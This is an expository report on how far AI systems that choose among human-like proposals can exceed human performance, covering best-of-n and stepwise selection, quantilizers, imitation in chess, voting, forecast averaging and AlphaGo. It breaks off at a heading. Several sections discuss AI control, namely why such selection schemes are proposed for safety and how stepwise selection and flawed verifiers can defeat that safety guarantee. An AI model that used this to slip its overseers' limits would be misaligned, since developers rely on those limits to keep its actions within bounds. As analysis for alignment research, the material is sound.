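# The capability ceiling of AI systems that select among human-like proposals

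## What it means to select among human-like proposals, and what selection can add

Selection among human-like proposals is a design for AI systems with two parts, a generator and a selector. The generator learns from records of human behavior to produce what a person might produce in the same situation, such as a chess move, a paragraph, a computer program or a plan. The selector picks one candidate from a batch of these and never writes its own. It can be a human overseer, a model of the overseer's judgment, a suite of automatic tests, a vote or a numerical score. A candidate counts as a human-like proposal if a good model of human behavior gives it a non-negligible probability, and the system acts only on such candidates.

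Suppose a company wants to cut its electricity bill. The generator writes a hundred plans like those building managers write, and the selector picks the one with the highest predicted savings. Tampering with the meter to show lower usage might produce larger apparent savings than any of these plans. But few managers would propose that, so it probably won't be among the hundred.

The usual alternative to selection is reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the generator itself so that outputs that earn reward become more likely. With enough RL, a system can develop behavior that no person has ever shown. Imitation learning, by contrast, trains a model only to reproduce what demonstrators do, without rewarding outcomes.

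AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, wanted systems that select among human-like proposals because this rules out strange and dangerous actions without anyone having to list them. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, on Arbital, the researcher Paul Christiano remarked that most approaches to AI control struggle to keep behavior as intended while capabilities grow. He contrasted these with apprenticeship learning, in which an AI imitates an expert's demonstrations and the hard part is performance.

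The simplest version has no selector. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, also by Christiano, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it wouldn't carry out an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless the user would. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an early formal version with a selector, called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, it starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. This limits the expected harm to at most 1/q times that of sampling directly from the trusted distribution.

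A system confined to what people might do may be stuck at roughly what people can do. Christiano suggested getting past this limit by bootstrapping, in which the AI imitates a human helped by earlier AI assistants. If nothing gets past the limit, the scheme has a competitiveness problem, because developers may not use a safer method that performs much worse than the alternatives. So it matters how far above human performance selection can go, and that depends first on what "above human performance" means.

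### Four ways of exceeding humans

The most useful definitions come from the economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. He takes a set of questions with true answers and compares the AI's average squared error with four human benchmarks. The weak benchmark is the error of the average person, and the medium benchmark is the error of everyone's averaged answer. The strong benchmark is the error of the best individual, and the super-strong benchmark is the error of the closest answer anyone gave to each question.

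A small example shows how much these can differ. Three people answer two questions, and the true answer to both is 100. Ann answers 92 and 120, Ben 130 and 98, and Carla 114 and 118.

| Grade | The AI must do at least as well as | Mean squared error to match |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | 315 |
| Medium | the averaged answer | 144 |
| Strong | the best individual (Ann) | 232 |
| Super-strong | the best person on each question | 34 |

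The averaged answer beats Ann because Ann's and Ben's errors partly cancel. If Ann had been exactly right both times, averaging in Ben's and Carla's answers could only have made the result worse. This is why, as Cunningham points out, nobody can say in general whether the medium or the strong grade is harder. He thinks imitation can reach the first three grades fairly easily, by averaging out noise and combining different people's expertise, but that the fourth needs something more. On some tasks the fourth is impossible by definition. For example, if a sentence means whatever people take it to mean, no machine can be more right about its meaning than people are.

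Suppose the candidates are real people's answers, one from each person, and the selector is infallible. Given the answers above, it returns Ann's 92 and then Ben's 98, for an error of 34, which is exactly the super-strong benchmark. A perfect selector among real answers always ties the fourth grade, because the benchmark already consists of the best answer anyone gave. The selector cannot return 100, for example, because nobody gave that answer.

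An imitator loosens this limit. It models the distribution that the human answers came from, and one can sample from it repeatedly. A panel of a hundred people gives a hundred answers, while an imitator of the same panel can give ten thousand, some of which may be closer to the truth than any of the panel's answers. For that to happen, the imitator's answers have to vary the way people's do, including in the tails, where the rare excellent answers are and the training data is thinnest. If every sample repeats one typical reply, ten thousand samples are no more useful than one.

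### What drawing many samples buys

Take first a task where an answer is simply right or wrong. Let p be the probability that a single draw from the generator is correct. Then n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The literature mostly uses pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a generator solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, a hundred samples contain a correct answer about 1% of the time, a thousand about 10%, ten thousand about 63%, and fifty thousand more than 99%. Drawing more samples therefore raises pass@k from near zero to near one without any change to the generator.

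If p = 0, pass@n is zero for every n. A generator's support is the set of outputs it produces with probability above zero, and no amount of sampling will produce anything outside it. A language model usually gives every string of text at least a minute probability, so nearly everything is in its support in the strict sense. But a correct answer with probability 10^-30 is in practice as unreachable as one with probability zero. Whether sampling is likely to find a correct answer depends on how 1/p compares with the number of samples somebody is willing to pay for.

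Most tasks have better and worse answers, and the standard method for these is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one the selector scores highest. The gain depends on how the candidates' quality is distributed. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the methods and a table of values for a normal distribution. If quality follows that distribution, the best of 10 draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above, and the best of a million about 4.9. On a test with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 essays would average about 65, the best of 100 about 75, and the best of a million about 99.

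If answer quality is normally distributed, the expected best of n draws keeps rising with n, but it stays below √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, a limit that grows very slowly once n is large. For ten billion draws, slightly more than the number of people alive, the expected best is about 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, and doubling the draws adds roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. An imitator of a hundred-person panel can therefore pass the panel's best answer (ten thousand draws give about 3.9 standard deviations, against the panel's 2.5), but an imitator of the whole species needs billions of draws just to match the best answer that everyone alive would give to a single question. If the distribution has fatter tails, the best draw keeps improving for longer, and if answers have a natural maximum, it levels off sooner.

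A more general form of this limit assumes nothing about the distribution. Naming one of n items takes log2 n bits, so a selector that picks one of n candidates adds at most log2 n bits of information to the result. For a million candidates, that is about 20 bits, or twenty yes-or-no decisions. Writing a program of a few hundred lines takes far more than twenty decisions, and the generator has to get the rest right by itself.

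The bound is also why the scheme appeals to people who worry about safety. Best-of-n can only select an output that appears in the batch, so it can make any particular output, harmful or useful, at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. An action that humans would take once in a billion cases has at most a one in a thousand chance of being selected from a million draws.

### Selecting one step at a time

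All this holds for selection among whole answers, but many tasks come in steps, and a selector can intervene at each one. *KV-Rescue* (2026), a paper on the efficiency of language models, describes the method as engineers now use it. The generator proposes N candidates for the next step of a solution, and a process reward model, which scores partial solutions, rates each candidate given the steps already taken. The system commits to the highest-rated candidate, adds it to the solution, and repeats.

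A safe with twenty dials of ten digits each shows how much selecting at each step can add. Someone who has to set all twenty dials before trying the handle may need up to 10^20 tries. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the same person needs at most ten tries per dial, or two hundred in all.

Stepwise selection from a generator works in the same way. Taking the best of 10 candidates at each of 20 steps requires 200 evaluations, and each chosen step comes on average from about the top tenth of what the generator offers at that point. A run with no selector would land in the top tenth at all 20 steps with probability 0.1^20, or 1 in 10^20. Each step contributes up to 3.3 bits of selection, and the whole run up to 66 bits. Using the same 200 evaluations to choose among whole answers contributes less than 8 bits.

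The figure of 10^20 somewhat overstates the advantage of selecting at each step, since an answer can be very good overall without being very good at every step. Suppose the quality of an answer is the sum of twenty independent, normally distributed step scores. Choosing the best of 10 candidates at each step takes 200 evaluations and yields a total about 6.9 standard deviations above the average answer. Matching that total by choosing the best of many complete answers would take around 200 billion samples, which is well below 10^20 but still vastly more than 200. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a case of this kind, with additive scores, and finds that the number of samples needed for whole-sequence selection grows exponentially with length. The quality of a long sequence averages over many parts, so most sequences score close to the mean and exceptional ones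 are rare.

Selecting piece by piece also saves work with real language models, though far less than with the safe. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) selected responses block by block and reached the same reward as whole-answer selection with up to ten times fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) ran a similar comparison on 1,024 prompts, scoring each method by its worst result across several objectives. Choosing among 4 candidates for every block of 16 tokens (word fragments) beat choosing among 16 complete responses of 256 tokens, while generating about a quarter as much text. The savings are probably smaller than with the safe because half a sentence gives a much weaker signal of progress than the click of a dial.

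Stepwise selection weakens the safety argument as well. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) observes that selecting block by block in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete sequences, and that the distance from the original generator should therefore grow in proportion to the number of selections. Each step in the example above is something a human might well do. The twenty steps together may be a course of action that no human would hit upon in the lifetime of the universe. "Nothing humans would be very unlikely to propose" is then true of the parts and can be false of the whole, and anyone who wants the promise to cover whole plans has to give up most of the extra power. (Quantilizers have a related weakness: MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games.)

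This power also depends on somebody or something being able to judge single steps. Without the clicks, opening the safe again means searching 10^20 combinations. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) made this condition precise in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. Their verifier checks whether the beginning of an answer can still be continued into one that satisfies the requirements. They proved that access to such a verifier can make an intractable generation problem tractable, even in very simple settings.

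Christiano notes in his Arbital essay that a classifier for a board game may easily tell a winning sequence of moves from a losing one but be unable to tell a good move from a bad one, because a move's value depends in a complicated way on everything that follows. He suggested having the system explain why each step it proposes is desirable, so that the classifier has more information to judge by.

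A selector that is nearly always right may still not be enough. If it keeps a sound step 95% of the time and one bad step ruins the answer, a twenty-step answer survives with probability 0.95^20, about 36%. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier grow during generation until standard methods fail catastrophically. The paper proposes letting the system backtrack by erasing recent steps at random, with probabilities that depend on the verifier and the generator. This method is more robust to verifier errors, both in theory and in the paper's experiments.

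### What holds the ceiling down

In this report, the selection ceiling is the best performance achievable by selecting from a fixed generator's outputs. It depends on what the generator can produce, how many samples the budget allows, and how well the selector identifies the best ones. A system can fail on any one of these while doing well on the other two, and each failure has a different remedy.

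An imitator's range of behavior differs from that of the people it imitates. It can leave out things they do and add things they don't. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example of an imitator that produces too little. A human stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a human does. By many natural measures of resemblance, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time. Everyone wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly instead, but the human never does that. Christiano concluded that this kind of imitation gives no real guarantee that the machine will do only what the user would do.

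An imitator trained on limited data will also give some probability to actions the human would never take, because the data don't fully determine what the human would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) distinguishes two rules. Staying close to an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over many possible models of the human, amounts to "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The safer rule, "Don't do anything I might never do", requires a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action zero probability if any sufficiently plausible model does. Such an imitator may leave very little to choose from, in which case the system should ask a human for help. A more permissive imitator raises the capability ceiling, but it also admits proposals that aren't human-like, and the scheme's safety depends on excluding those.

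**Limits on the number of samples.** The first success takes 1/p draws on average, so making p ten times smaller requires ten times as many draws. Human review time is often a tighter limit than computing time. An overseer who spends one minute on each candidate needs about four working weeks to review ten thousand of them, and more than eight years to review a million. For large n, the overseer therefore has to hand the selection to tests or to a learned model of human judgment.

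Pass@n counts a success whenever any answer in the batch is correct, even if the selector can't identify it, so it doesn't measure how well the selector judges. Suppose a generator is right once in 10,000 times, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About 99 in 100 accepted answers will be wrong, and drawing more samples won't improve that ratio. For 99% of accepted answers to be correct, the checker must accept no more than about one in a million of the wrong answers.

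Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the generator and the selector limit the result together. They measure the generator by its coverage of good answers. In the simple case where the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, and the generator gives that answer with probability p, their coverage coefficient C is 1/p, so that a large C means poor coverage. They measure the selector by ε², the average squared error of its scores over the generator's outputs. For any selection method, however many samples it uses, there are cases in which the result falls short of the ideal by at least

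¼ · √(C · ε²).

With p = 0.0001 and a typical scoring error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.25. The shortfall can be much larger than the typical error because that error is an average over all outputs. A selector can have that average error by scoring almost everything perfectly and being completely wrong about one output in every ten thousand, and the rare outputs are the ones that selection is meant to find.

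Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical threshold, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer that the selector badly overrates. They saw this happen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a general-purpose reward model as the selector. As n grew, the chosen answers' scores kept rising, while their accuracy rose at first and then fell. Their more cautious selection rule avoided the decline, but it cannot remove the shortfall in the formula, which applies to every method.

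The source of the selector's judgment also matters. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes language models trained on human judgment, which rarely go beyond human expertise, from newer ones trained against some source of truth in the world, which can. Cunningham argues that extra computation on a single problem soon stops helping with the first kind, since one query already returns what an expert would think, while using billions of tokens on one problem can be worthwhile with the second. He is writing about training, but much the same should hold for selection from a fixed generator. A test that runs the program or checks the proof can identify an answer better than any the test's writers could have produced, whereas a model of what human raters like can do this only as far as the raters can recognize a better answer.

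## Chess imitators and human crowds: combining many weaker judgments

A vote is a selector that works even if none of the voters can prove which answer is right. It picks the answer most voters favor, which is sometimes better than what any one of them would have chosen. In imitation learning, a model trained on many people's behavior can act much like a vote among those people if we slightly change how we sample from it.

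### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Microsoft hosted a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and the public. Kasparov played White, and anyone with an internet connection could vote on Black's moves. The World Team, as the voters were known, played the move with the most votes. Four coaches aged 14 to 19, including Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American women's champion, each recommended a move. Their advice appeared at 3 p.m. New York time, together with Kasparov's latest move, and voting closed at 9 the next morning (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*).

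Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that about 5,000 people voted on each move. Between 90 and 95 percent of them saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

Many of the votes were poor. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* reports that 2.4% of the votes on one turn went to illegal moves, and that moves experts thought obviously bad sometimes got up to 10%. These votes did little harm because they were spread over many moves. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, as a reader noted under the essay. If half of 5,000 voters pick at random, each move gets about 80 of their votes. If the other half split between two sensible moves, at least one of those gets 1,250 or more. A bad move could win only if many of the bad voters chose the same one.

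On move 10 the team played a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. Krush had found the move, checked it with two grandmasters who trained her, posted it on the bulletin board and written to another coach about it before the vote. Kasparov later called it a great move. From then until move 50 the team always followed Krush's recommendation, even when the other three coaches disagreed with her. She also kept a public tree of analysis, which recorded the possible moves, the best replies and the refutations found so far. Stronger players began sending her their ideas, among them Alexander Khalifman, who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during the game.

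Kasparov beat the World Team after 62 moves and four months. He said he had often been unable to tell who was ahead, and that he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. Complete tables of perfect play, which became available years later, show that the World Team, playing Black, could still have drawn at move 54. Étienne Bacrot, one of the coaches, recommended a move that draws, but the voters chose a losing pawn advance that Krush and others on the bulletin board preferred. Their advice rested partly on tables for simpler positions with fewer pieces, which were a poor guide to the actual position. The World Team lost a drawn position because it failed to select a good move that had already been proposed.

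Both sides had computer help, so nobody can say exactly how much of the World Team's strength was human. Volunteers formed a Computer Chess Team and offered an online service for evaluating endgames. The team expected an ending with two queens on each side and asked for a full computer analysis of it, which Nalimov, Wirth and Haworth (1999) supplied. Kasparov had human advisers and strong programs of his own, including Deep Junior, and he could read the World Team's discussion. Nielsen reports Kasparov's view that the team probably went wrong at one point by relying too much on computers.

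Nielsen concludes that the team played better than any of its members could have alone. Several of his readers disagreed. One, who played chess by correspondence, argued that a day per move removes much of a champion's advantage, since anyone can consult books and try out moves on a real board. He thought the team's strength came from Krush and Khalifman, and that the crowd followed them. Another, who had voted in the game, said he had stopped reading the other coaches by move 18. Kasparov said he was really playing against Krush's management team, but Krush rejected this and stressed how many people had contributed.

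The skeptics seem right that counting votes explains little of the result. The World Team of 1999 collected ideas from several strong players and tested them against each other before anyone voted. An earlier public vote against another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had far less coordination, and Karpov won easily. The 1999 result is also from a single game, which the World Team lost.

### A chess model stronger than the players it imitates

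Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran a cleaner test, with no coaches or discussion. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on written records of games that people had played on the website Lichess. The database held about a billion games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. (On Lichess 1500 is a middling amateur rating.)

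The models were small, with 50 million parameters. They learned to predict the next character of a game record, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

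The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the likeliest outputs. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. At temperature 1, it plays them at those rates. At 0.1, the rates are about 79%, 21% and 1%, and at 0.001 it practically always plays the first move.

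At temperature 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1000 was therefore rated about 450 to 500 points above every player it had learned from, and a player with that lead should score more than 90% of the points. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The gain came from a fairly small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Playing at temperature 0.001 instead of 1 raised that chance by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. One would expect weak players to improve this way, since they often play reasonably until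 they make one serious blunder.

### Why low temperature acts as a vote

Zhang and colleagues say that a model "transcends" its sources if its average reward is higher than that of the best expert in its training data. They first prove that a perfect imitator can't do this, even with unlimited data, if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. The imitator learns the average of the k experts' probabilities,

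f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)],

where f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Its expected reward R is then the average of the experts' rewards,

R(f̄) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)],

and an average can't be larger than its largest member. Sampling from this imitator at temperature 1 amounts to picking an expert at random for every move and doing whatever that expert would do.

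The argument fails at temperatures near zero, because the model then always gives the answer with the highest average probability. This removes errors that differ from player to player, but makes shared errors more frequent. Suppose three players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time and makes a favorite mistake the other 60%. If the three mistakes are different, the imitator assigns 40% probability to the good move and 20% to each mistake. At temperature 1 it finds the good move 40% of the time, as the players do, and at temperature near zero it finds it every time. But if all three players have the same favorite mistake, that mistake gets 60%, and at temperature near zero the imitator makes it every time.

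The paper proves that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the model's most probable answer does. It gives two situations where both beat the best expert. In one, a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes responds at random. In the other, each expert is right in one area and guesses elsewhere. For example, suppose ten such experts face a position with 30 possible moves, one of which is best. The expert who knows the area always plays the best move, and the other nine choose at random. The best move then gets an average probability of 13% and every other move gets 3%, so the most probable move is the best one even though nine of the ten experts are guessing.

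Combining weak judgments can help even more when the errors are spread over many wrong answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a large set of facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about them. Each expert got 20% of the facts right and made independent random errors on the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. On any one fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer while the other 80 mostly gave different wrong ones, so the correct answer was usually the most common.

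### What correlated mistakes do to a vote

When a question has only two possible answers, all the wrong votes go to the same one, so a vote gives the right answer only if most voters are right. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the number of correct votes averages about 61, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only when there are 50 or fewer correct votes, about two standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 98% of the time.

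Now suppose all 101 judges learned the subject from the same textbook and repeat its errors. They are always right or wrong together, so the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge.

Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose one question in five misleads 80% of judges, and each judge is right 70% of the time on the other questions. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70%). The table shows how often a majority is right in each case.

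| Judges' errors | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| A shared trap on one question in five | 60% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| Identical | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The shared trap makes almost no difference with 11 judges, but with 101 it accounts for nearly all the remaining errors. Adding a million more judges won't help, because the majority is wrong on those questions. The early gains from adding judges are therefore a poor predictor of the highest accuracy voting can reach. With enough judges, a vote is right on exactly those questions where the right answer is the most popular one.

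This is also why voting usually misses rare good answers. If a generator solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, the right answer will almost never win a vote among its samples, unless each wrong answer is even rarer. A test that recognizes the right answer would find it in the same batch. Voting doesn't require an outside check on the answers, but it discards the rare successes that make drawing many samples worthwhile.

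Zhang and colleagues think correlated errors may explain why their model capped at 1500 failed. They suggest that a player rated 1000 can be treated as a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 cannot be treated as a noisy version of one rated 2000, because all players at 1500 miss something that the stronger player sees. As evidence, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred often in the data, and found that variety fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

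The measure mainly covers openings, the beginning of the middlegame and endgames, because most positions after about move 16 occur only once. Stronger players may also agree more often because they are right, so less variety doesn't necessarily mean more shared error. Another explanation fits the ratings equally well, which is that a small model without the board position as input may be unable to get much past 1500 whatever games it is trained on. Training the same model on stronger players' games would help distinguish the two explanations.

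The paper also reports that lower temperature improved language models' answers on a reading comprehension test. But Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. In the chess experiment, the model's good moves were all moves that its weak teachers already played fairly often.

### Five ways for an imitator to gain

Cunningham thinks an imitator can outperform people through five mechanisms, the first of which is removing noise. Abreu and colleagues sort the possibilities into three types. In their "skill selection", a model learns from whichever people know a subject, without a separate selector.

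| Cunningham's mechanism | Source of the gain | Type in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | People's scattered errors cancel out | Skill denoising |
| Specialization | People write mostly about what they know | Skill selection |
| Interpolation | Facts known to different people combine into a new answer | Skill generalization |
| Priors | The model's starting assumptions fit the world better than people's | No direct counterpart |
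| Tacit knowledge | The model learns judgments that people can make but not explain | No direct counterpart |

**Specialization** works because an imitator predicts the answer of whoever is likely to be writing. Questions about water come mostly with answers from people like hydrologists, so the model answers like a hydrologist. By the same logic, Cunningham notes, it should answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. This mechanism can work even at temperature 1, because the experts are no longer equally likely to answer every question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the imitator can beat both only if

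E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question and g is the probability that the expert is the one answering it. In words, each has to write more on the questions where they are better than the other.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert accurate knowledge of only 1% or 10% of them. They varied how closely the experts stuck to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert's chance of writing down a fact equaled their accuracy in that area. At the loosest, experts wrote down a fifth of the facts even in areas where they knew nothing. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better when the experts were stricter.

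A hotel bill, similar to an example in Cunningham's formal model, illustrates **interpolation**. Two guests, Ann and Ben, know that a room with breakfast and parking costs $150. Ann knows that it costs $130 without breakfast, and Ben knows that it costs $135 without parking. Neither knows the price of the room alone. A model that learned from both can work out that breakfast costs $20 and parking $15, so the room alone costs $115. If Ann and Ben also wrote down guesses about prices they didn't know, the model would probably average the guesses with the facts, and might then be less accurate than Ben about the price without parking.

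Real language models are worse at this than the arithmetic suggests. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that needed two linked facts, where no expert knew both. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of a company's founder when one expert knows who founded the company and another knows where that person was born. A model with a billion parameters answered only 34% of the new questions correctly, even after training on 80,000 two-step facts that single experts did know. Guessing from which names and relations tend to occur together got about 20%. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%.

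Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to more than 60%. According to the paper, this splits a question nobody can answer into two questions that somebody can. It also lets a selector work one step at a time.

Better priors would let a model find a pattern that people had missed in their own records. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomers' observations whose predictions follow a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. Its answers would depend on the wording of the request. The model would answer a question about where Venus will be on a certain date as an astronomer would, but it might give the true position if asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people this way, but he pointed to work going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas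 made better clinical judgments than experts when there were only a few facts to weigh.

**Tacit knowledge** is the mechanism closest to selection among proposals. Many people can tell that a paragraph is persuasive or a picture attractive but can't produce one as good themselves. A model that learns these judgments can serve as the selector in best-of-n. Cunningham cites an experiment that trained models on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers apparently had no explicit incentive to meet the raters' criteria. The experiment also used the ratings to train the generator, so it doesn't show how much selection alone would have achieved with the same judgments.

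All of these gains start from something people already know, have recorded, or can at least recognize. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which presumably means acquiring an ability that none of the sources had and that one couldn't build by combining their abilities.

### Averaging forecasts

Forecasters usually give numbers, so a crowd of them can average instead of voting. For squared error there is an exact rule for what this gains:

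average member's error = error of the average + spread of the members around the average.

In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Carla, the three people's squared errors averaged 315, while the squared error of their averaged answer was 144. The difference, 171, is the spread of their answers. Since the spread is never negative, the averaged answer always does at least as well as the members do on average, and the improvement equals the spread. The same rule applies to probability forecasts under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

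Correlated errors limit averages just as they limit votes. Suppose n forecasters are each right on average, with error variance σ², and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging the forecasts of a hundred people whose errors are independent reduces the expected squared error to 1% of an individual's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces it only to about 31%, and even an unlimited number of forecasters would not reduce it below 30%, which is about what three or four independent forecasters would achieve.

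Repeated forecasts from one language model are likely to be highly correlated. Averaging a thousand of them removes the randomness of sampling, but if the model is wrong about a fact relevant to an election, the error will affect all thousand. Combining different models should help more, to the extent that they make different mistakes. Ten different models can easily produce a better combined forecast than ten copies of a single model that is slightly better than each of them.

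Averaging forecasts can also lose information. Suppose an event's probability starts at 50%, and three forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the pieces are independent, together they make the odds 343 to 27, or about 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%, which would be right if all three had read the same poll.

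The forecasts are identical in both cases, so an imitator trained only on them would learn to output 70% each time. A selector choosing among the three forecasts couldn't return 93% either, because no forecaster proposed it. To reach 93%, someone has to look at the evidence behind the forecasts and work out how much of it overlaps.

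## AlphaGo: searching over moves that human players would make

A vote ranks proposals by how many people favor them, but a program playing a board game can also simulate each proposed move to see where it leads. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play Go, combined this lookahead with a model of what strong human players would do. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

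Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves. No computer can examine more than a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so a program needs a way to choose which moves to examine and judge how good the resulting positions are.

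### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's generator was a policy network, a neural network that gives every legal move a probability. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how it was trained on 160,000 games by strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server. At its best, it predicted 57% of the human moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. A much simpler model, also trained on human games, predicted only 24% but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo used the simpler model for playouts, in which the program quickly plays a game to the end to see who wins.

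To judge positions, Silver and colleagues first copied the policy network and improved the copy by RL. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to play the moves from games it won. It soon beat the original in more than 80% of games. They then had it play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner from that position.

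During a game, AlphaGo repeated four steps for as long as the clock allowed:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves already in the search tree. At each position, take the move a with the highest value of Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the move's average score so far, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant.
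2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it and let the policy network assign probabilities to its moves.
3. Score the new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one playout.
4. Update the average score of every move on the path that led there.

The second term in the formula raises the priority of moves that humans favor. It shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search gradually relies more on the scores. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

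AlphaGo played better with the human-imitating network as its move generator than with the RL copy, even though the RL copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans choose a diverse range of promising moves, while RL optimizes for the single best one. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the RL copy's games than on the imitator's games.

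### What each part was worth

Silver and colleagues rated several versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. Each version had five seconds per move.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Search with the value network and playouts, but a cruder move predictor | 2077 |
| Search with the policy network and value network | 2177 |
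| Search with the policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Full program on one machine | 2890 |
| Full program on many machines | 3140 |

On the same scale, the best commercial program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1929, and Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2908. The policy network alone was rated between a program ranked 2 dan and Crazy Stone, which was ranked 6 dan. So the network was probably weaker than the players it had learned from, unlike the low-rated chess imitators of the previous section. Adding search raised its rating by almost 1,400 points.

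More computing power helped less and less. In a separate test at two seconds per move, increasing the number of graphics processors from 8 to 176 raised AlphaGo's rating from 2890 to 3140, but a further increase to 280 added only 28 points. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that selects among a fixed generator's proposals.

The version on many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their formal match, but won only 3–2 in five informal games with less thinking time. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that this version had larger networks and a better-trained value network. The value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo had played against itself using search, and the team repeated this process several times.

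### Move 37

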